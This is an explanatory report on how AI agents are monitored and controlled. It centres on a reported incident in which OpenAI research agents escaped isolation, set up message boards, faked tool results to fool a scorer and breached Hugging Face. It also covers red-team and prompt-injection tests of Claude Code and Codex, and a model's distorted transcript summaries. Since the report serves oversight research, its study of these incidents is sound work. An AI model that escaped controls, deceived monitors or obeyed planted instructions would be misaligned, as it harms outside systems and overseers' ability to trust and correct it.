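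Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read in six days, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model's mistakes included omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart, inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and writing a summary that didn't make clear that an agent's action was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

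OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also says that trying not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell how a less cautious report would have differed.

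### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main research model by 25 July. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring.

OpenAI also turned the incident into a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task while taking ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products rather than the company's simpler research set-up.

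That is a large effect, but OpenAI didn't give the original rate. If 5% of agents would attack without the change and 0.05% with it, ten agents would still attack in an experiment with 20,000. METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that a single agent started the main message board.

In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident with its new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This supports OpenAI's earlier claim of more than a day's warning, but the company ran the test itself and already knew what the monitors needed to find.

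An incident in September provided better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Detection and response had improved greatly since June, but OpenAI had again failed to isolate its agents.

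The new monitoring has four layers. The first looks for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and the second uses another model to review the agent's reasoning and tool use. In the third, an investigating agent can read the entire run. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs and other data, which makes falsified tool calls easier to detect.

To check the first layer, OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the first layer doesn't flag. If reviewers find three real cases in this sample, the first layer has probably missed about 60. This lets OpenAI estimate misses without relying on employees' reports, but it can't reveal cases that the second layer would also miss.

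METR and Redwood later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses, according to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. By November, OpenAI said it monitored all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### Testing a fix on new attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a more controlled test of Claude Code's auto mode. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks included attempts to leak data, threats related to AI safety and many other kinds of failure. Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of the successful attacks, with recommendations.

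Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public and what state its files were in. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, seen and unseen, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

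These figures are roughly consistent. Of 1,000 attacks, the original classifier would miss 120. The new one would catch 60 of these but miss about 18 of the other 880, for a total of about 78 misses. A company that retested only the original 120 misses would not find the 18 new ones, so it also has to rerun the cases that its controls already handled.

Because Anthropic never saw the second set, the improvement on it is good evidence that the changes did more than block particular attacks. The fall from 12% to 7% is weaker evidence, because those figures also include the attacks Anthropic used to make the changes. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attacks or say how the changes affected false alarms. It warns that 7% isn't the miss rate for real use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

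Anthropic's earlier attempts to fix the classifier by rewording its instructions had failed. Apollo's results suggest that some mistakes came from missing information, which rewording could not supply. The classifier can now get some of that information, for example by checking the state of a repository before it judges a command that could discard unsaved work.

### Fixing only the last case

OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July shows that a correct repair can fail to prevent the next incident. Staff removed the exposed credentials, blocked the known route to administrator access and rebuilt the server, which also cleared the message board. Agents soon reached the internet by another route and set up a new board.

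The staff had repaired a faulty server, but many agents still had impossible tasks and strongly tended to keep trying. The internal team's observations from May might have prompted a broader response.

A broader test would have checked whether agents could reach the internet or exchange messages by any means. OpenAI is now developing automated attacks on its own research systems that could help check this. Apollo's method also helps expose fixes that block only the last attack, because they will do badly on unseen ones.

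### Rules that nobody removes

Rules are easier to add than to remove. A user who adds a broad allow rule to get through a busy afternoon may still have it a year later. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, the share of Claude Code's command-line users with their own allow rules for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Rules that block actions accumulate too. If each new rule wrongly stopped 0.1% of harmless runs, independently of the others, 50 rules would stop about 5% of them. After an incident, people can easily justify a new restriction by pointing to the harm, while the lost work is spread over many later runs. Some rules also stay in place after the systems they were written for are gone. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment, so a rule about how agents there may use it would no longer protect anything.

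Storing each rule with the incident that prompted it and the test it has to pass lets staff remove the rule in a trial environment and see whether the test fails. If the test still passes, another control may have made the rule unnecessary, or the test may no longer reproduce the danger. VEPA automates part of this review by switching off rules that later cases contradict.

### Causes outside the record

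Even a nearly complete set of transcripts can leave important causes unknown. Early on 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once, including all those METR had identified as the main coordinators. The attack then lost much of its momentum. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs but couldn't establish what, so it is unclear whether a control worked or OpenAI was lucky.

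The agents' behaviour may also have begun in training, before the evaluation. OpenAI searched past training records and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the runs that contributed to the main research model. Training had sometimes rewarded this probing. This makes training a plausible cause, but OpenAI says only that it may have contributed. METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of whether it did.

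A trace also doesn't record the reasoning of the people who respond to an alert. OpenAI's technical report doesn't explain why on-call staff advised letting the run continue on 27 June. They may have lacked information or authority, or misjudged the danger, and each problem would need a different remedy. One of the main complaints in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that the report doesn't include any employee's reasoning.

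California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company knew its models were dangerous and ran them in a flawed environment without enough supervision, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. Testing that claim requires evidence of what staff knew and when. Proposals for mandatory investigations are meant to secure this evidence, which a voluntary investigation can leave out.

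## Whether monitoring reduces incidents

OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, but it made many other changes at the same time. If it has fewer incidents next year, nobody will be able to tell how much of the improvement came from the monitoring. Finding out would require comparing similar agents with and without monitoring.

### What a fair comparison needs

An incident is a harmful or unauthorised action that took effect, so an attempt that the software blocked doesn't count. The useful quantity is the number of incidents per unit of agent activity, such as per session:

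rate ratio = (incidents per session with monitoring) / (incidents per session without monitoring)

A ratio of 0.5 would mean that monitoring halved the incident rate. The formula has to include activity because companies keep giving agents more work. If a company's agents caused 20 incidents in 100,000 sessions last year and 30 in 300,000 this year, the rate halved even though the total rose by 50%.

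The result can also depend on whether incidents are counted per month or per unit of work. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If those users also had 10% more incidents a month than other users, they would still have 12% fewer incidents per pull request (1.10/1.25 = 0.88).

A comparison of agents with and without monitoring has to keep permissions and tasks the same in both groups. A company that adds monitoring often tightens its agents' permissions in the same week, and any drop in incidents caused by the tighter permissions is then attributed to the monitor. Or the company trusts its new monitor and gives the agents more access, and the incidents caused by the extra access hide any reduction due to monitoring.

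The cleanest design assigns sessions to two groups at random. The same monitor could run in both, with alerts from one group sent to people who can act on them and alerts from the other stored unread. Few companies would leave alerts about serious harm unread, but they could agree to act on the most severe alerts in both groups and limit the experiment to the rest.

A staged rollout is easier to defend. The company turns on monitoring for one team at a time, in random order, until every team has it. The teams still waiting serve as the comparison. A new model or a busy season affects all the teams at once, so it doesn't distort the result as it would in a simple before-and-after comparison.

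Random assignment works badly if agents in one group influence agents in the other. Suppose half of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had been under effective monitoring, and the monitor had stopped the one that started the main message board. The unmonitored half would also have behaved better, so the trial would have shown little difference. Agents that can reach the same servers therefore need to be in the same group.

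Incidents are also rare, so a trial has to be large. A trial needs about 49 incidents in the unmonitored group and 25 in the monitored group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a monitor halves the incident rate, at the usual 5% significance level. If one unmonitored session in 10,000 leads to an incident, that takes about 490,000 sessions in each group. A company with 10,000 sessions a day would need more than three months to fill both groups. A small company would have too few sessions to run the trial alone, but the vendor of a popular agent could run it quickly.

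### Why better monitoring can make the record look worse

Most companies have no comparison group, only a count of the incidents they know about. That count depends on how hard they look. If a company that relied on its staff to notice incidents installs a monitor, the count may rise even if incidents don't become more frequent.

| Invented case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 60 |
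| Share noticed | 30% | 80% |
| Recorded incidents | 30 | 48 |

True incidents fell by 40%, and recorded ones rose by 60%. In general:

change in recorded incidents = change in true incidents × change in the share noticed

Here that is 0.6 × 2.67 = 1.6. The recorded count would have fallen only if the new monitor detected fewer than half of the incidents. A manager who judged the monitor by the monthly count would therefore prefer one that detected fewer incidents.

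The error can also make the monitor look more effective than it is. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions, and the monitor detects 80 and blocks all of them. Anyone who counts incidents with the same monitor will see a fall from 80 to zero, while the true number has fallen from 100 to the 20 that the monitor missed.

A trial can avoid both errors by counting incidents in a way that the monitor doesn't affect. PocketOS would have learned of its deleted database with or without a monitor, because its service went down. A company could count restorations from backup, reversed payments and customers' complaints. It could also have people read a random sample of sessions from both groups without telling them which group each came from. Severe, obvious damage is the easiest to count fairly, but it is rarer, so the trial would have to be even larger.

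Two independent sources can also give an estimate of the incidents that neither found. In the invented case, suppose customers report 20 of the incidents after the change, and the monitor had recorded 16 of those 20. This suggests that the monitor notices 80% of incidents, so its 48 records imply about 60 in total:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (48 × 20) / 16 = 60

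The estimate is right only if the incidents customers notice are no easier for the monitor to detect than other incidents. They are usually easier to detect, which makes the estimate too low. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' reports had the same weakness.

### Anthropic's comparison from real use

Anthropic has published a comparison based on Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

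One scale measured the severity of the harm. A 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 was damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which let Anthropic set aside harm that users had requested.

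Among flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. In auto mode, where a classifier decides, the share was 2.4%. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested. But if each level includes everything above it, as "7+" does, the same few severe sessions are counted repeatedly, so agreement across levels is weaker evidence than it would be if the levels didn't overlap.

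Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions. With 200 in each mode, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 3.9 percentage points would run from about 0 to 8, so chance could explain it. With 2,000 in each, it would run from 2.6 to 5.2.

The larger difficulty is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, whereas a user choosing between the modes needs the share of all sessions:

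harmful share of all sessions = share flagged × harmful share of flagged sessions (+ any harm in unflagged sessions)

Suppose the pipeline flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions. Of those flagged, 63 would involve serious harm. If it flagged auto-mode sessions at the same rate, 24 of the 1,000 flagged would involve serious harm. But if it flagged about 2,600 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, about 63 would involve serious harm, and auto mode's advantage would disappear.

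The pipeline might flag the two modes at different rates. Auto mode lets Claude work for longer without stopping, and a longer session contains more that a safety system could flag. Anthropic doesn't say what makes the pipeline flag a session, but if a blocked command can cause a flag, the auto-mode group will also include many sessions in which the classifier prevented the harm. Those sessions would lower the percentage without showing that fewer sessions went wrong overall. Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do damage, so comparing the modes per session could be unfair to auto mode. A comparison per hour of work or per pull request might have favoured it more.

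The grading model may have made mistakes, and these matter most if they differ between the modes. On the second grading scale, it has to judge whether the user had agreed to the action. The classifier got nearly the same judgement wrong in most of the misses Anthropic examined. If the grader tends to make the same mistake, it will be too lenient on some of the actions that the classifier let through.

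For that bias alone to explain the whole gap, the grader would have to overlook 62% of the harmful auto-mode sessions and none of the harmful manual ones. But if the grader overlooked 30% and the pipeline flagged auto-mode sessions 1.8 times as often as manual ones, the two biases together would explain roughly the whole gap. Anthropic could check the grader by having people regrade a random sample without knowing which mode each session came from.

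Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so the people using it had chosen it. A programmer working directly on a live database might well have kept manual approval out of caution. Manual sessions would then include more damage to live systems because they involved more live systems. Medical researchers face the same problem when doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, who then do worse than patients who don't take it.

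The change of default in August allowed a better comparison, because it applied to the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers and API users still had to turn auto mode on. Anthropic could compare the change in the rate of serious harm between the two groups over the same weeks. To avoid self-selection, it would have to count everyone whose default changed, including people who switched back. Enterprise customers differ from individual subscribers in many ways, so changing the default for users in a random order would have been better still. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would soon make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, and it could also stagger that change at random.

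Even a perfect version of this study would only compare two ways of deciding whether an action may go ahead. In both modes, a person or a classifier can stop a harmful command, so the study doesn't measure the effect of adding monitoring at a company that had none. Its result fits the experiment with planted commands, in which the classifier blocked far more of them than the paid testers did.

The comparison also leaves out people who bypass the permission checks. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiredness with prompts was pushing its engineers to do this. If manual approval drives some people to turn off the checks, it is partly responsible for the harm in their sessions. A study that counts only sessions where people approved each action will make manual approval look safer than it is.

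### The same attacks with the checks on and off

Laboratory tests can hold the tasks fixed. For one such test, Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 situations in which a web page or other outside source contained instructions meant to redirect the agent. A successful attack would have caused a real user irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of data or passwords. The testers ran each situation ten times. They had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so all the models in the test faced them for the first time.

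The test included Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each with its automatic permission checks on and off.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, checks off | Attacks that succeeded, checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic presents this as evidence for auto mode, but its own row shows little about what auto mode does. If three Claude models each faced 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160. The classifier had almost nothing left to prevent, so the result reflects well on the models but would have been much the same with a mediocre classifier.

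The Codex row is more informative about checks. Successful attacks fell from about 137 to 42 of 720 attempts, a drop of 69%, with the same model facing the same attacks. Ten runs of the same situation aren't independent tests, so the uncertainty is larger than 720 attempts would suggest. A competitor of OpenAI paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its checks shortly before Anthropic published the results. Still, a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

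This is evidence that a check made before an action can prevent harm from planted instructions. It doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the trace afterwards, which would have stopped none of the 137 attacks. It also doesn't show how often such a check would prevent harm in ordinary work, where attacks are much rarer and many harmful actions are the agent's own mistakes.

Companies also cite the number of actions their checks refuse. The classifier has refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic calls "evidence it's doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured, a harmless session in which the classifier judges 26 calls has a 10% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10). Gusto would have to review the refused actions to show that the classifier was right to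 refuse them.

Individual cases are more convincing evidence that monitoring prevents incidents. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public site for sharing code. Auto mode blocked the command and prompted the user to decide what to do. Without the check, the report would almost certainly have been published, because the command was ready to run. A handful of such cases shows that auto mode's classifier sometimes prevents harm, but not how often.

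### A survey that could support either conclusion

Surveys of companies have larger samples but support much weaker inferences. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, surveyed 2,575 IT and engineering staff in 2026. *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) reports that a quarter of organisations have put agents into production without any monitoring. Young, who directs New Relic's content marketing, concludes that organisations that watch what they have built are "moving faster and paying less for it".

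The answers from the 278 respondents at financial firms are a useful test of this claim. The business site Under30CEO reports them beside those of the wider group.

| | Financial firms | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact outages at least weekly | 30% | 36% |
| Monitor AI applications | 42% | 47% |
| Monitor AI agents | 38% | 44% |
| Time to find a problem | 35 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Time to fix it | 49 minutes | 54 minutes |

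Under30CEO introduces the outage figures by claiming that "better visibility pays off in fewer and shorter outages". But the financial firms monitored their agents less than the wider group did, so a reader could naively take the table to show that monitoring agents causes outages.

That conclusion would be just as unjustified, because averages for two groups don't show whether the firms that monitor their agents have fewer outages. The two invented patterns below both match the survey's totals of 30% and 36%.

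| Share with weekly outages | Financial, monitors agents | Financial, doesn't | Wider group, monitors agents | Wider group, doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring goes with fewer outages | 20% | 36% | 26% | 44% |
| Monitoring goes with more outages | 40% | 24% | 46% | 28% |

New Relic could distinguish between them by comparing firms in the same industry that do and don't monitor their agents. Even then, the two groups probably differ in other ways, such as how many engineers they employ.

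Financial firms have several other reasons to suffer fewer outages. New Relic's *$1.8 Million Per Hour*, published in January 2026 and based on the previous year's survey, describes them as cautious about new technology. More of them had automated parts of their incident response (53% against 41% across all industries), and they were well ahead in monitoring networks and security. The main figures followed the same pattern that year, with 29% of financial respondents reporting weekly outages against 35% overall, and 50% monitoring AI against 54%. The gap is probably real because it appeared two years running, but it may have nothing to do with agents.

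Another comparison by New Relic points the opposite way. App Developer Magazine's *Relic research shows high impact IT outages carry $76M median year* reports that 23% of organisations with "full-stack observability" had weekly outages in 2025, against 40% of those without it. The term means monitoring infrastructure, applications, security, users' experience and logs. An organisation that can afford to monitor all five can probably also afford better engineers and spare servers, which may explain some of the difference.

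Outages are a poor measure of harm by agents because an agent can do harm without causing one, for example by emailing a customer's records to a stranger. In the 2025 survey, financial firms most often named network failures (37%), problems in releasing software (34%) and changes to the systems around it (32%) as causes of outages. An agent might contribute to the last two.

Young adds that organisations that don't watch their systems are "accumulating risk that hasn't shown up in the numbers yet". This may be true, but no result of the survey could count against it, because even if unmonitored firms had fewer outages, Young could still say that their risk hadn't shown up yet.

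The survey is more useful as a reminder that monitoring can shorten incidents without making them rarer. According to Young, organisations found and fixed problems faster than the year before, and the average annual cost of outages fell slightly, from $76 million to $74 million, but the share of organisations with several serious outages a day roughly tripled. Studies of agent monitoring should therefore record how long each incident lasted and what it cost, as well as how many there were. Faster detection and repair help only when the damage grows with time, as it does in an outage. If an agent has sent a confidential file to the wrong person, finding out after 35 minutes instead of 41 makes little difference.

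### What happened when police officers wore cameras

Other fields have run trials of observation. Police forces in the United States and elsewhere bought body-worn cameras quickly during the 2010s, hoping that officers would use less force when recorded. *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies, some of them randomised, that compared officers with and without cameras.

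| Outcome | Average change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints against officers | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Use of force by officers | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Arrests | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
| Activity that officers start themselves | +3.8% | −5.2% to +13.5% |
| Calls to the police | +2.6% | −3.0% to +8.6% |
| Assaults on or resistance to officers | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |

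Only the fall in complaints is statistically significant, and only barely. If cameras had no effect on any of these six outcomes, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one would appear statistically significant. The interval for force includes a reduction of almost a fifth, so the result doesn't show that cameras fail. But the estimated effect on force is modest for a technology that many people expected to transform policing.

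Detection is a problem for the complaint counts too, but here recording may lower the number of reports. Complaints may have fallen because officers behaved better, or because people complained less about the same behaviour. Someone planning an exaggerated complaint might drop it on learning that there was a recording, and so might someone with a fair complaint who expected the police to control the footage. Lum and colleagues say we can't tell from the studies whether encounters improved or reporting changed. A company that counts complaints about its agents would have the same difficulty if it announced that it had started recording the agents.

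Many of the trials were probably also contaminated. An officer without a camera may work beside one with a camera, and then both are filmed. This makes the two groups more alike and hides part of any effect, just as a message board shared between monitored and unmonitored agents would.

The trials mainly tested recording, and police forces differed in what they did with the footage. Lum and colleagues note that the research hadn't addressed whether cameras strengthen the systems that hold officers to account. Footage that nobody reviews is much like an activity log that nobody reads. The weak average results are consistent with recording doing little by itself, but also with follow-up doing little. Only a trial that varied the follow-up could distinguish between these explanations.

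Monitoring may work better when those being monitored don't control the record. Police forces that gave officers little discretion over when to turn on their cameras seemed more likely to see a fall in the use of force. An officer who can turn off the camera before an arrest is in a similar position to an agent that writes its own log. But the camera evidence comes from comparing different forces, and a force that is strict about cameras is probably strict about other things, which might explain the difference.

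Lum and colleagues suggest that forces try using footage for coaching, training and internal investigations. Researchers have since begun to test a version of this in Arizona. *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?* describes randomised trials of Truleo, a system that uses AI to review officers' footage. In early 2024, two police departments of about 80 officers each started six-month trials, one with 35 officers and the other with 55. If both groups in a trial wear cameras, any difference between them comes from reviewing the footage rather than recording it.

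Trials of this size can't reveal much about rare events. If each officer received one complaint a year, the 90 officers would receive about 45 during the six months. Detecting even a halving in the complaint rate would require about 74 complaints. The trials could more plausibly detect changes in things that happen every shift, such as how officers speak to people.

### Why watching software is different

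The police results can't be assumed to apply to AI agents, because cameras are supposed to work by affecting how the person being filmed thinks. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, the plan for another randomised trial, sets out the usual theory. A camera deters people by signalling that the authorities are more likely to catch and convict wrongdoers, and it encourages acceptable behaviour by making people more self-aware.

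Both effects require someone who notices the camera and cares about the consequences, and even people often don't notice it. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most people who dealt with the police couldn't remember whether the officer had worn a camera.

An agent may have no information that it is being monitored. Even if it does, it can't lose a job or get a criminal record. It also usually starts each session with no memory of what followed the last one, so a reprimand after one session doesn't affect the next unless someone includes it in the instructions. Recording alone would therefore probably change agents' behavior even less than it changed police officers' behavior.

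Agents' behaviour can still depend on whether they expect someone to check their work, and in one case that expectation helped to cause an incident. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn about a scorer that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. Some of them also faked tool results to fool it.

A company could cheaply test whether monitoring reduces incidents by dividing agent sessions into four groups. It would tell the agents in two groups that a monitor was reading their work and tell the other two groups nothing. In one group of each pair, a monitor would actually read the traces and someone would act on its alerts.

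| | Agent not told of a monitor | Agent told of a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No action on alerts | Baseline | Effect of expecting to be watched |
| Action on alerts | Effect of follow-up | Both effects together |

If the top two cells had the same rate of incidents, the theory behind body cameras wouldn't apply to that agent. If the top right cell had a lower rate, the company would have found an almost free way to reduce incidents, though it would need to check that the agent was behaving better rather than hiding its mistakes more carefully.

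Software does have one advantage over people when it comes to follow-up. Coaching an officer changes one officer, and perhaps not for long. A changed permission rule applies to every copy of an agent from the next tool call, and retraining a model changes every later session that uses it. The effect on a year's incidents depends on how many of them share a cause that someone can fix:

incidents = λT − λre(T − D)

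Here λ is the number of incidents a week without follow-up, T the number of weeks, r the share of incidents with recurring causes, e the share of those that the fix prevents, and D the delay in weeks before the fix.

When agents repeat the same mistakes, a slow review of their records is far better than none. Suppose a company's agents cause ten incidents a week, 60% of them from recurring causes, and a fix prevents 80% of those. Over a year, the company would have 520 incidents if it only kept records, about 275 if it made the fix after one week, and about 318 if it made the fix after ten weeks. The nine-week delay would add about 43 incidents, compared with 245 if the company never acted on its records.

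Fixing causes afterwards prevents fewer incidents when most causes don't recur. If only 10% of incidents come from recurring causes, fixing those causes within a week still leaves about 479 of the 520. A vague request about one set of git branches may never recur in the same form, and a rule written after the incident would protect branches that no longer exist. Preventing such incidents requires a check that can stop the action the first time an agent tries it.

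## What the law requires of those who hold the records

A company that records its agents' actions may have separate legal duties to keep the records, look at them, act on what it finds and tell others. A law can impose one of these duties without the rest. If a law required only storage, a company that stored every trace for a year and never opened one would comply.

| Duty | Legislation | Voluntary texts |
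|---|---|---|
| Keep records | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | NIST's work on agent standards |
| Look at them | EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 72; California's SB 53, for risks from a developer's own use of its models; Illinois' SB 315, through annual audits | White House accord; Singapore's framework |
| Act on them | EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 73; SB 53, which holds developers to their own published plans | Singapore's framework |
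| Tell others | EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 73; SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | Singapore's framework, on telling users what an agent can do |

Much of this legislation doesn't apply yet. California's duties began in January 2026, but New York's don't begin until January 2027. The EU's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

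### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act calls the company that develops an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.

The article specifies what logs must contain at a minimum for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for an agent that screens job applicants, so its provider has to work out whether to log the arguments of each tool call.

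Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs the company controls, so a company that buys an agent as a service doesn't have to keep the vendor's records. Six months may also be too short to reveal bias in a hiring agent's decisions.

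Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system in line with its instructions, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A firm that found its hiring agent unfairly rejecting older applicants would therefore have to stop using it.

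Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Deployers must assign this work to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. People often approve dangerous actions without noticing the danger, so a named overseer is weak evidence of oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends documenting who reviews the system, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

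*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs, which record inputs, outputs and tool calls, miss failures in how people delegate work and exercise oversight. The logs that Article 12 requires may therefore not capture these failures.

Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, including data from deployers. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the national authority. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must usually report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure.

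The provider must also investigate. To keep a hasty repair from destroying evidence, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

### Why most business agents fall outside it

These articles apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems used in particular areas, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

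An agent that tidies code, pays suppliers or answers email is normally in neither group. The PocketOS agent, which deleted a car rental database while working on software, wouldn't have been covered, though the same model would be if a company used it to choose between job applicants. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, whereas the damage at PocketOS depended on what the agent's credentials allowed it to do.

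Other laws still apply to these agents. Under the EU's data protection law, losing personal data can count as a breach even if nobody steals it, and a company generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of a breach. Under separate rules in the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Those rules put no duty on the business that runs an agent built on such a model.

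Even for covered systems, the Act's high-risk duties start later than originally planned. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of these duties were due to start. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already on the market before these dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

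Companies may need the extra time. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that regulators are assuming monitoring infrastructure that most companies don't have. They cite the Act's requirement that people "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. A company that started logging in 2026 could use the delay to test whether its reviewers catch planted errors, but nothing requires it to.

### American states and voluntary rules

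California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the most powerful models (those trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations). They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own evaluations, not in a product.

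These developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers only death or injury caused by stolen models or by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an agent deletes a customer's database without hurting anyone, that doesn't qualify.

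New York's RAISE Act also applies to large developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, while California allows 15 days. Neither law limits how long a developer may take to discover the incident.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which at least require someone to look at the records. Annual audits are too slow to catch individual incidents, because the average delay between an incident at a random time and the next audit would be six months. They would be better suited to testing whether the monitoring detects planted harmful runs.

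There is no comparable federal law. In September 2026, IAPP described the chance of Congress passing AI safety legislation before the November election as remote. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor's findings would go to a board with the power to stop a project, but the board also has commercial reasons to keep the project going. The accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable.

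The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops voluntary technical standards, began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. The initiative covers how to identify agents, limit their authority and log their actions so that tampering can be detected. A standard could fill some of the gaps in today's logs, such as missing arguments. NIST can't force anyone to adopt a standard, but a customer could require it in a contract.

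Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, covers ordinary business agents as well as high-risk ones. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and keep monitoring the agent once it is in use. Following this advice might have saved PocketOS's database. Companies in Singapore are not legally required to follow it.

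### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

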